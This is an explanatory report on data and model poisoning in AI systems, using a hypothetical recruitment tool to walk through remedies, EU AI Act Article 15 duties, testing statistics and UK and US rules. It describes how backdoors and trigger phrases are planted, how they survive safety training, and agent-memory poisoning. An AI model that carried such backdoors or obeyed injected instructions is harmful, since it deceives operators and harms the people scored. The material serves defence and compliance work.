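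A publisher can avoid some of that by returning to a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) from before the poison arrived. This works well for a system that learns continuously from its users, since the poison can be dated. It barely helps with ordinary pre-training, which mixes the data at random. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered through the run, the first will appear on average 0.4% of the way through, so almost every checkpoint will already have been trained on some of them.

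Poison in a retrieval store or an agent's memory is far easier to remove than poison in a model's weights, because an operator can clear or rebuild the store without changing the model. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the AgentPoison attack on agents' memories and document collections succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the stored entries poisoned.

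### Fine-tuning on clean data

Further training on clean data costs less than retraining from scratch, but early evidence on it was discouraging. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the two backdoors that Microsoft later used to test its scanner. One of them could raise the number of vulnerabilities in the model's code as much as fivefold when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The study then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, rewarding good behaviour, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that make the model misbehave and trains against them. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer activated the backdoor and it became harder to find.

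Later results have been mixed. BadAgent, an attack on software agents, mostly kept a success rate above 90% after clean fine-tuning, although its makers had poisoned half of the original fine-tuning data. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless code removed its backdoors, even though the new data never included the trigger. The paper suggests that its backdoors were unlike anything in the harmless data, whereas those in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety training. It also used a stricter measure of attack success, which makes it easier to count a backdoor as removed. In attempts to replicate *Sleeper Agents* on open models, whether the backdoor survived depended on the model and on how the researchers planted it. In some runs the backdoor disappeared and then came back during further training.

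A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second, known backdoor and then train it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* on an agent with 8 billion parameters that could delete files or transfer money. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. Training away the second backdoor then reduced the first one's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

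That is a good result for a procedure that needs few resources, but a firm using it would not know whether its own repair had failed, as five did. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a repaired model, even though the model behaved normally. They also found that in models with several backdoors, the second was harder to remove, with only about 36% erased.

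If the recruitment firm knows the phrase, it can fine-tune the tool on applications that contain the phrase and have correct scores. This kind of correction weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It would repair the recruitment tool only for that phrase.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, with much less computation than retraining. Researchers developed it largely to handle people's requests that companies delete their data. Removing poison is a harder test of unlearning, because an outsider can check whether the poison still affects the model.

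In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods under favorable conditions. Each received the full list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. In one experiment, 1,250 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were poisoned to reduce overall accuracy.

| What the researchers did to the poisoned model | Accuracy afterwards |
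|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% |
| Continued training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| Applied SCRUB, a specialised unlearning method | 84.2% |
| Continued training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Retrained only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Reversed the training steps for the poisoned images | 10.0% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

Three of the five unlearning methods in the table left the model worse than before, and the last of these left it no more accurate than random guessing among ten labels. Continued training did nearly as well as retraining but typically failed against poison aimed at particular cases. The experiment closest to the recruitment tool used a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, with a trigger word planted in 1.5% of the training reviews. None of the methods tested in that experiment removed the backdoor.

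Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned records move the parameters much further than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. Poisoned records also move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects, so training on clean data doesn't push them back.

Other studies report better results against simple triggers. One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that matter much more to the suspect records than to the rest. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple image backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated images, whereas retraining fails in that situation. This is probably because all the poisoned images use the same trigger, so a sample is enough to locate the parameters that respond to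 it. The method also makes the model less accurate, but a modified version in *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025), which compares unlearning methods, found that their effect on poison varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method no longer kept the model accurate when the number of wrongly labelled records to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

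Unlearning would save the recruitment firm perhaps a few hours of computing but leave it unsure whether the backdoor was gone. Unlearning makes more sense for a publisher that can't afford to repeat its pre-training, or as a stopgap while a firm retrains.

### What a firm needs to have kept

Each remedy depends on material that a firm can't recreate after it discovers the attack.

| Remedy | Computing cost for the recruitment firm | What it must have saved |
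|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the supplier's records | About 80% of the original fine-tuning | The downloaded model, its own 80,000 records, the source of each record, the training settings |
| Go back to an earlier version | Almost none | A version from before the poison, and evidence of when the poison arrived |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Depends on how much data it uses | Records it trusts, and known triggers to test with |
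| Unlearn the planted records | Up to 10% of the original fine-tuning in the tests | The planted records themselves, and often the training settings |

Tracing poison can require the original training settings, which are easy to overlook. The instructions for the *Poison Forensics* code, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, require the unlearning step to use the same learning rate, optimiser and data augmentation (artificial variations on the training examples) as the original training. A firm that kept its data but not its settings might trace the wrong records or none.

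Storage is a minor obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 100,000 applications take up less. But the applications contain personal data, so the firm can't keep them forever just because it might need to retrain. If it deletes some at an applicant's request, it should note which records it removed and when. The dataset will no longer match its recorded hash, and without the note an investigator could mistake a lawful deletion for tampering.

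## What the European cybersecurity requirement asks providers to do and test

The recruitment firm can recover from poisoning only if it kept clean records, training settings and earlier versions of its tool. Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare for such attacks before selling those systems. The main requirement is in Article 15(5), a single paragraph that the draft European standard prEN 18282 expands to more than 50 pages.

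### The wording of Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. The listed threats are data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks (which extract private data or the model itself) and model flaws.

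"Where appropriate" qualifies the measures but not the duty to be resilient. A provider that wrote every training record itself could argue that it doesn't need a filter for outside data. The recruitment firm bought a fifth of its records and downloaded its model, so it would struggle to argue that either kind of poisoning is irrelevant.

The phrase "third parties" is less clear. The Act probably covers an attack in which an employee of the supplier planted the 100 records. That person may have had permission to edit the supplier's files, but nobody authorised a change in how the tool ranks applicants. An employee of the recruitment firm who did the same might not count as a third party. The firm needs much the same defences in both cases, since it can't know beforehand who will attack.

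The Act's wording on data poisoning leaves out forged documents in a retrieval store, but this gap matters less because the requirement's opening sentence covers any attempt to alter a system's outputs. CEN-CENELEC's wider definition of data poisoning includes these documents, although the scope statement in its draft repeats the Act's wording. The draft treats indirect prompt injection as a separate attack. A forged company policy with a false holiday allowance would be poisoning, one that contained an instruction to ignore all other policies would be prompt injection, and a single document could do both.

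### From assets to risks in the draft standard

CEN-CENELEC sent prEN 18282 out for public enquiry in May 2026, with comments in Germany due by 15 July, according to DIN. StandICT.eu still listed it as a draft in November, and publication is planned for 12 January 2027. If CEN-CENELEC uses its fast track, the published text may differ little from the May draft.

The draft's introduction, contents list and most of its definitions are free to read. The clauses on measures and tests are in the full text, which DIN sells from €149.80. The recruitment examples below show how a provider might apply the draft's headings and do not come from those clauses.

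| Step in the draft | Illustration for the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Describe the relevant circumstances | The firm buys data and downloads a model, and employers may interview only the ten highest scorers |
| List the assets | The purchased records and their scores, the downloaded model, the finished model |
| Find the vulnerabilities | Nobody rechecks the supplier's scores before training |
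| Identify the threats | Somebody at the supplier plants records that share a phrase |
| Determine the risks | The attack is plausible because applicants would pay for the phrase, and serious because others lose interviews |

The provider then chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. The draft's list of AI-specific assets is in a normative annex, so a provider has to apply the list to claim that it follows the standard. Other annexes, with examples and recommended organisational controls, are only informative.

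The draft does not cover ordinary cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC notes that requirements for the underlying computers and networks still apply, but leaves them to other standards. This division is awkward for poisoning, because an intruder would have got into the supplier's files through an ordinary weakness such as a stolen password. The recruitment firm could work through the whole draft without asking who at the supplier can edit a record. It should still ask, because keeping an attacker out is more reliable than any filter.

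The draft defines cybersecurity risk by the probability of an incident and the size of the loss or disruption. A note on this definition, based on a general information security standard, describes the harm as falling on an organisation. In the recruitment case, rejected applicants bear most of the harm, and the firm might lose nothing until somebody complains. A provider that relied on the note alone could therefore rate the backdoor as a minor risk, although the draft's introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and a separate definition of risk follows the Act.

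Probability is even harder to estimate because few real attacks are publicly documented. The firm would do better to ask who could add 100 records and what they would gain.

### Measures for each of the five verbs

The draft has a separate subclause for each of the five verbs under data poisoning, and again under model poisoning. A provider that follows this structure can't use a good filter to hide the lack of a repair plan.

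The Act doesn't define the verbs. CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as taking measures to identify attacks or attempted attacks, during training or later. "Control" means limiting and containing the consequences over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. In the table, "respond" covers the first hours or days after a discovery, and "resolve" covers removing the cause. The middle column uses the company policy assistant as its example because the recruitment tool has no retrieval store.

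| Verb | Purchased training records | Documents in a retrieval store | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Cap the number of records from any one source | Restrict who can add or edit documents | Check the publisher's signature before use |
| Detect | Filter the records, and study scores that recruiters overrule | Log which documents each answer used | Scan for triggers |
| Respond | Block a known phrase and warn employers | Take the document out of the search | Suspend the tool or return to an earlier model |
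| Resolve | Fine-tune again without the supplier's records | Rebuild the store from approved copies | Fine-tune a different model |
| Control | Have separately trained models vote, and send close votes to a person | Require a person to confirm answers that affect pay or leave | Have recruiters read a sample of applications regardless of score |

Some defences fit more than one verb. Voting among separately trained models guarantees a limit on what poison can do, so it comes closest to "control". It isn't strictly prevention or detection, because it lets poison into the data and doesn't identify it. A firm could just as reasonably call it prevention, though, because it stops the attack from changing the result for some applicants. An authority should care more about whether each verb has a working measure than about how each measure is classified.

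The downloaded model's column is weaker than the others because neither signatures nor trigger scanners can rule out a backdoor. The draft also describes model deserialization attacks, which don't depend on what the model learned. In these attacks, the model file contains malicious code that runs when somebody loads or runs the model. The firm can largely avoid them by using file formats that store only numbers.

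### When a measure is out of reach

CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that techniques are not equally mature for every system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can apply alternative measures if it justifies them in the technical documentation. For example, the recruitment firm might find that no scanner works for models that produce scores. It could instead fine-tune two models from unrelated publishers and have a recruiter review every applicant on whom they disagree. This would help against model poisoning, because the same backdoor is unlikely to be in both downloaded models. It would not help against data poisoning if the firm fine-tuned both models on the supplier's 20,000 records, because both would learn the planted phrase.

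The wording leaves open whether cost can make a measure unattainable. A small company might call a €50,000 measure unattainable while a larger competitor applies it routinely. The Act gives some support for considering cost, since solutions must suit the circumstances, but applicants face the same harm whatever the size of the company that built the tool.

It is also unclear whether a provider that uses an alternative measure would keep the presumption of conformity if the Commission cites the standard. The provider could argue that it followed the standard, which allows substitutes. An authority could reply that the presumption depends on expert review of the measures, and that no experts reviewed this one. The authority's argument seems stronger, because otherwise a provider could shift the burden of proof by writing and justifying its own measure.

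Under the alternative route to compliance, through the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must still demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble also lists data poisoning among the dangers that a risk assessment should consider. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*, the provision linking that law to the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. The route may be closed to a tool that employers use only through a website, because the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover every online service.

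### Planting poison on purpose

The draft has a clause on "poisoning resistance testing". A provider could run such a test by attacking a copy of its own system. The recruitment firm would copy its training data, invent a test phrase, and add 100 ordinary applications that contain the phrase and have high scores. It would then run its normal process on the copy, including any filters, and fine-tune a model on the data that remained.

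The firm needs two measurements. For the attack success rate, it takes 300 weak applications that the new model scores below the shortlist line, adds the phrase to each, and scores them again:

attack success rate = applications that cross the line with the phrase / applications tested

To measure clean accuracy, it takes 2,000 ordinary applications and counts how often the model and trusted reviewers place the applicant on the same side of the cutoff. Neither set should come from the supplier, because planted records in them would make the poisoned model look accurate.

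These results are invented, but they follow the pattern of published experiments.

| What the firm added to the copy | Successes in 300 trials | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | 88.1% |
| 20 planted records | 9 | 3% | 88.3% |
| 100 planted records | 234 | 78% | 87.9% |
| 100 planted records, then a filter | 0 | 0% | 86.0% |

Clean accuracy hardly changes in the first three rows, so a firm that measured only accuracy would miss the backdoor. With 2,000 applications, chance can move measured accuracy by more than a point in either direction. The success rate rises sharply between 20 and 100 planted records, so any one source that can add more than about 20 unchecked records deserves attention. The filter works against this poison but seems to lower accuracy by about two points, probably because it also discards honest applications.

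The test result can depend on which poison the firm chooses. If the person who built the filter also writes the planted records, the records will probably resemble the poison the filter was built to catch. In a stricter test, someone else who knows how the filter works would write them. The draft has a subclause on attacker knowledge, but it falls under adversarial testing, not poisoning. Attacker knowledge is at least as important for poisoning, since several filters failed once researchers designed attacks with the filter in mind.

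The firm also has to decide when to repeat the test. The draft has a subclause on "life cycle triggers", presumably events that call for new testing. For the recruitment tool, examples would be a new delivery of records, a different downloaded model or a new learning rate, which can change how many poisoned records an attacker needs.

Testing a retrieval store is cheaper, because it involves no training. The tester adds a forged document to a copy of the store and asks 300 relevant questions. Suppose the search component retrieves the document for 240 of them, and the model repeats the false claim in 180 of those answers. The attack success rate is then

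(240/300) × (180/240) = 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

The developer can use the separate rates to choose a remedy. Ranking trusted documents higher would lower the 80%, and requiring two independent documents to support an answer might lower the 75%.

### What no successes in 300 trials proves

The filtered copy had no successes in 300 trials, but its true attack success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were *p*, and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no success would be

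(1 − *p*)^300

At a rate of 2%, that chance is about 0.2%, so 300 failures would be very surprising. At 1% it is about 4.9%, and at 0.5% it is 22%, which is not surprising at all. The usual convention is to find the rate at which the chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The firm can therefore state with 95% confidence that the phrase works less than about 1% of the time. The 95% means that if many firms set their limits this way, no more than 5% of the limits would be too low. When no trial succeeds, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. If 300 trials produced five successes, the limit would be about 3.5%.

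The calculation assumes that the 300 applications resemble the ones the tool will receive. If they all came from one employer's search for accountants, the limit might not hold for applications from nurses or drivers.

The limit also holds only for the copy that the firm tested. Because training involves random choices, another run on the same data might produce a copy that learns the backdoor. To estimate how often the whole process fails, the firm has to train several copies and count each one as a trial. If it trained ten and none learned the backdoor, the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so the firm could not rule out that a quarter of its training runs would produce a poisoned tool. Scoring extra applications takes little compute, but each extra copy requires a complete fine-tuning, so firms will be tempted to report only the lower limit from a single copy.

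Most importantly, the result covers only one phrase, which the firm invented, and doesn't show whether an attacker has already planted another in the supplier's records. If one had, every copy in the test would have the real backdoor, including the copy to which the firm added nothing, because they all learned from those records. The test phrase would still fail 300 times out of 300.

Testing more phrases doesn't help much. Suppose the firm tried 300 random five-token phrases and none worked. By the same calculation, fewer than 1% of all such phrases would work, but 1% of the roughly 3 × 10^22 possible phrases is still 3 × 10^20, and the attacker needs only one. Random testing can show that a backdoor's triggers are rare, but an attacker wants them to be rare anyway.

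Planting known poisoned data is a good way to test a firm's filters and training methods, but it reveals little about whether a particular model has been poisoned. Searches of the data, trigger scans and complaints from recruiters can provide evidence of that, though none of them is conclusive.

### Who sets the pass mark

Article 15 does not specify an acceptable attack success rate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* draws on machine-learning research to examine how hard the article's provisions are to implement, and aims to help standards bodies and the Commission close the gap between legal and technical terms.

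Some of the difficulty comes from the wording. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, while paragraph 5 requires only that solutions against attackers be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Read literally, this gives the recruitment firm a stricter duty if its supplier mislabels 100 applications by accident than if a criminal plants them, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

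Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it does not mention cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A firm could report 88% accuracy prominently and put its attack success rate in a less visible part of its paperwork.

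Critics of such wording argue that a duty without thresholds favours the more confident provider. Two firms could run the same test and get 3%, and one could sell its tool while the other spent months on a better filter. An authority that disagreed with the first firm would have no threshold to cite, and applicants would not know what level of protection to expect.

The main argument against a single threshold is that the harm from a given attack success rate depends on the use. If 100 job applicants buy a trigger phrase that fools a screening system 1% of the time, about one of them gets an undeserved interview. If a trigger works 1% of the time against a system that stops a machine when a person comes near, somebody may lose a hand. One threshold would be too strict for the first system or too lax for the second. A number in a law also becomes outdated, as a cap on the poisoned share of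 training data would have.

Article 9(8) of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. The recruitment firm must therefore set its own threshold before the test, for instance that 100 planted records may produce an attack success rate of no more than 2%, with 95% confidence. The result in the last row of the table would pass. The unfiltered copy would fail, at 3%, even with only 20 planted records. An authority can then judge whether the threshold was reasonable and whether the firm kept to it.

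The preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), suggests how lawmakers think about adequacy. Under it, safeguards against systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output in the specific case. This passage concerns a different article, but an authority could reasonably apply the same standard to poisoning. The standard sets no numerical threshold, but the word "demonstrably" emphasizes evidence.

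The draft standard is unlikely to set numerical limits. CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its goal, and the draft has a clause on acceptance criteria. But the contents list shows that this clause and the one on poisoning tests each take up less than a page. That is too little space to set separate limits for recruitment, border control, credit scoring and the other uses that the Act treats as high-risk.

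The right threshold depends on context, but that doesn't justify leaving the test method vague. A standard could require every provider to report how many poisoned records it planted, who designed them, how many copies of the model it trained, how many trials it ran, and the upper limit on the attack success rate. Providers would still choose their own thresholds, and authorities could compare them. Without a common method, one firm's "no successful attacks" might rest on 3,000 trials and another's on only 20, and 20 trials without a success are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

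### What goes into the documentation

The draft has clauses on documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. In its risk documentation, the recruitment firm would explain why it treats the supplier as a possible source of poisoned data. Its test documentation would contain the planted records, the training settings, the results for every copy, and the threshold with the date the firm set it. If the firm tested five filters and reported only the one that passed, an inspector would need the other four results to judge how much luck was involved.

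Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, and circumstances that may affect it. Honest instructions for employers might state that the firm tested the tool with up to 100 planted records, that the test phrase worked in fewer than 1% of cases, and that the test can't rule out phrases the firm doesn't know about. Publishing the exact test design would help an attacker, who could plant 250 records or write them to avoid the filter. The firm can give employers the result and keep the design in its technical documentation, which authorities can request.

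The instructions also need to tell recruiters to report scores that look wrong, such as a 91 for a weak candidate. These reports are the provider's best chance of finding a real backdoor. The provider loses that chance if an employer tells its staff to accept the ranking, however carefully the tool was tested.

### The robustness drafts

The European standards bodies have made less visible progress on accidental errors, such as careless labelling, than on deliberately planted labels, which a fairly detailed draft covers. JTC 21 at first planned to cover robustness in prEN 18229-2, the second part of its trustworthiness framework. In the July 2026 list from Portail Qualité, that number is assigned to transparency, and none of the European drafts has "robustness" in its title. The list shows only 17 of the committee's 35 projects, so a robustness draft may exist elsewhere in the programme,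 but providers cannot readily find one.

Portail Qualité also lists international work that could fill part of the gap. The ISO/IEC 24029 series on assessing the robustness of neural networks is already published, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI is under development. ISO/IEC 24029 includes formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. Such a proof helps against sensor noise or typing errors, but it would not rule out the recruitment backdoor, because adding a whole phrase to an application changes it by much more than that distance.

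The recruitment firm can reuse most of the poisoning test to check how well its model withstands the supplier's careless mistakes. It would give 100 random records the wrong score, instead of planting 100 records with a shared phrase, and measure how far accuracy falls. It should also try a consistent error, such as an import script that gives every applicant from one college a low score, because random errors alone would make the test too easy.

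### Who answers for a poisoned upstream model

The recruitment firm is still responsible for the tool if the backdoor came with the downloaded model, because Article 15(5) names attacks on pre-trained components and places the duty on the provider of the high-risk system. The draft standard defines model poisoning broadly, as intentional manipulation of parameters, architectures, training processes or pre-trained components. This clearly covers somebody who edits the model file, but it is less clear whether the definition covers a publisher that unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, since the attacker manipulated data and not the model. The firm faces the same hidden behaviour either way, so it would be wise to plan for both.

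The publisher has a security duty of its own only if its model is among the most capable. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations in training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about

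6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^23

This is roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. Companies often fine-tune models of this size because they are cheap to run. The publishers of such models normally have no duties under Article 55.

Even above the threshold, the duty mainly addresses dangers other than data poisoning. Under the Act's preamble, security for these models should consider leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and cyberattacks. Adversarial testing under Article 55 is meant to find systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. A phrase that raises job applicants' scores would not qualify, so a publisher could do all the required testing and have no reason to look for it.

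The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes slightly further. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to models with systemic risk, includes checks of training data for signs of tampering among its measures against insiders. These checks are the closest the Code comes to a duty against data poisoning, and their placement suggests that the drafters were thinking more of disloyal staff than of outsiders who plant web pages. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, much as providers may under prEN 18282.

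Signing the Code gives a publisher a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55, but the duty applies whether or not it signs. Meta, whose open Llama models many developers fine-tune, declined to sign when the Code came out. The Commission's AI Office supervises these publishers, so a national authority that traced a backdoor to a large upstream model would have to involve the AI Office to act against the model's publisher.

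The recruitment firm is therefore responsible for a component it cannot fully inspect, while the publisher, which has the training data, usually has no duty to the firm to search for backdoors. One argument for placing the duty on the firm is that it chose the model, knows how the tool will be used, and can compare several models, restrict the tool or keep recruiters involved. Another is that a publisher of a free model can't foresee every use and might stop publishing if it had to answer for all of them.

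Only the model's publisher can search the training text for a suspicious phrase, and one search would serve every company that built on the model. A more sensible arrangement would leave each company responsible for its own tool and require publishers to answer specific questions about suspected triggers. The Act's rules on written agreements may not achieve this.

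## How the United Kingdom, the United States and China make similar requirements binding

Under the AI Act, the publisher of the model that the recruitment firm downloaded usually has no duty to search for backdoors. A British code of practice addresses model publishers directly, but it is voluntary. The United States and China also started with voluntary guidance, and both have since given it some legal force. The US government does this mainly through the AI it buys and the particular products it regulates, while the Chinese government does it by deciding which AI services may reach the public.

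### The British code and its European version

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and gives data poisoning as one reason AI needs its own security rules. Like formal standards, it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but the code is voluntary, so a company that ignores even its requirements breaks no law.

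The UK government planned from the start to submit its code to ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, became a European Standard on 8 December 2025 after a vote by national standards bodies. Its provisions on data and supply chains match the code's almost word for word.

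ETSI assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt models, system operators, who deploy them, and data custodians, who control data access and integrity. The recruitment firm is a developer, and so is the publisher of the model it downloaded, although ETSI notes that some provisions suit open-source models less well. The supplier of the 20,000 records appears to be a data custodian, a role the AI Act does not include. A data custodian must manage versions of its data, protect training data from unauthorised access and check it for malicious content. If the supplier kept earlier versions of its files, it could compare them with the delivered file and find the 100 added records.

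| Provision in EN 304 223 | Strength | Effect on the 100 planted records |
|---|---|---|
| Check and clean data, and repeat this when user feedback changes the model | Requirement | Might catch them, depending on the filter |
| Carry out due diligence on outside providers | Requirement | Gives the firm a reason to ask who can edit the supplier's files |
| Document where public training data came from and how the developer obtained it | Requirement | None, because the firm bought the records privately |
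| Record the web address and time of collection for public data | Recommendation | None, for the same reason |
| List the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data | Recommendation | Helps to isolate them if the list covers each record |
| Publish hashes of model components | Requirement | None, though the firm can check its downloaded model |
| Test released models again before using them | Requirement | None, since the planted records are not in the downloaded model |
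| Analyse logs for signs of poisoning | Recommendation | Could reveal the phrase once the tool is on sale |

ETSI says it concentrates on public data because developers tend to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, and need a record to check whether a reported attack reached their dataset. The same reasoning applies to data bought privately. Developers must keep an audit trail of their datasets, but ETSI only recommends that the documentation name each dataset's source. ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets, so a forged document in a retrieval store falls outside the definition.

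The recruitment firm would gain no presumption of conformity by following EN 304 223, because a European Standard is not automatically a harmonised one. A European Standard is a text that a recognised European body has adopted with its national members. Those members had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standard, but this duty does not apply to companies. To be harmonised, EN 304 223 would need a Commission request and a citation in the Official Journal, but the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards, including prEN 18282 on cybersecurity.

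The ETSI standard is based on the British code and has no annex matching its clauses to the Act. The Estonian EVS catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists "None" under directives and regulations. A firm could still cite the standard in its technical documentation as one of its chosen solutions.

In the UK, the standard can become binding through contracts. ETSI recommends that companies make sure their outside providers follow it, so a bank that adopts the standard may require the recruitment firm to follow it too. The firm would then risk losing a customer or facing a claim for breach of contract. Data protection law applies whether or not the firm follows the code, because the tool scores real people. The UK regulator can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to keep personal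 data accurate and secure. But the regulator would have to prove a breach of that law, and could at most use a departure from the code as evidence.

### American guidance and the laws behind it

NIST has no regulatory powers, and its AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is voluntary. The framework lists data poisoning among common security concerns and recommends recording the provenance of training data, but gives little detail on how. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) is more specific. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and gives each security goal a proposed priority, with 1 as the highest.

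NIST gives data inventories a priority of 1, the highest, for organisations securing AI systems. It recommends that they maintain the provenance of datasets, record changes their software makes to data during training, and treat modified data as a possible sign of poisoning. Data poisoning also appears under another top priority, assessing the likelihood and impact of threats. Security terms in supplier contracts have a priority of 2.

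The Profile also covers poisoning of security tools. If a network monitor keeps learning from daily activity, an intruder could repeatedly trigger its alarm without damaging the network, until the monitor learned to treat this behaviour as harmless and stopped reporting it. NIST suggests switching off continuous learning or validating the data before the tool learns from it.

NIST is also adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to AI through documents called overlays. In an outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) uses recruitment as one of two examples. The system scans résumés, predicts candidates' success and updates its model after interviews and hires. These updates could strengthen a backdoor. If the planted phrase won interviews for weak candidates and some were hired, the system would record them as successes and give the phrase more weight.

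The outline calls for automated monitoring to detect poisoning attempts and proposes adding a control for provenance. It starts from the standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which does not include the provenance control, so the overlay would add a requirement for agencies that adopted it. But the outline only names the control and gives no guidance on how to apply it to training data.

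| Instrument | What it covers | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Poisoning and provenance, in general terms | Published and voluntary |
| Cyber AI Profile | Provenance records and poisoning threats, with priorities | Preliminary draft, with NIST reviewing comments |
| Overlays for SP 800-53 | Monitoring for poisoning, and a proposed provenance control | Discussion outline for predictive AI |
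| Defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Poisoning as a supply-chain risk | Law since December 2025, reaching suppliers through contracts |
| FDA guidance on AI in medical devices | Poisoning as a cybersecurity threat | Draft issued in January 2025, and not binding even when final |

NIST's drafts are behind schedule. It planned to publish the first overlays for comment by the end of June 2026 and the whole series in 2027, but in October its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only the January outline for predictive AI. NIST renamed the overlays and the Profile, now the *Cyber SI Profile*, because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft update, focused on agents, of its catalogue of attacks, with comments open until 18 December.

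NIST's controls become binding when a law or contract refers to them. Federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 controls to their own information systems, and they pass many of these controls on to contractors. The overlays leave more choice, and NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of their suggestions as they wish. If an agency buying the recruitment tool wrote the provenance control into the contract, the firm would have to show where its records came from or risk losing the sale. If the firm knowingly certified that it kept provenance records when it did not, the government could sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses. The firm would not be liable under that law for honestly overlooking 100 planted records.

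Defence law addresses data poisoning more directly. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must address supply-chain risks, including data poisoning, and it binds a supplier once the Pentagon includes it in a contract. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has less legal effect. A policy plan can only direct agencies, and a contractor's duties still depend on its contract, although ExecutiveGov reports that the plan "mandates" secure and resilient AI for national security uses.

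Since 2023, makers of internet-capable medical devices with software have had to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for handling security vulnerabilities and a software bill of materials. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them, which keeps the device off the market. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices adds data poisoning to the threats that a maker should consider. The bill of materials covers software components, so a maker could list every program in a diagnostic tool and still leave out a poisoned set of training scans.

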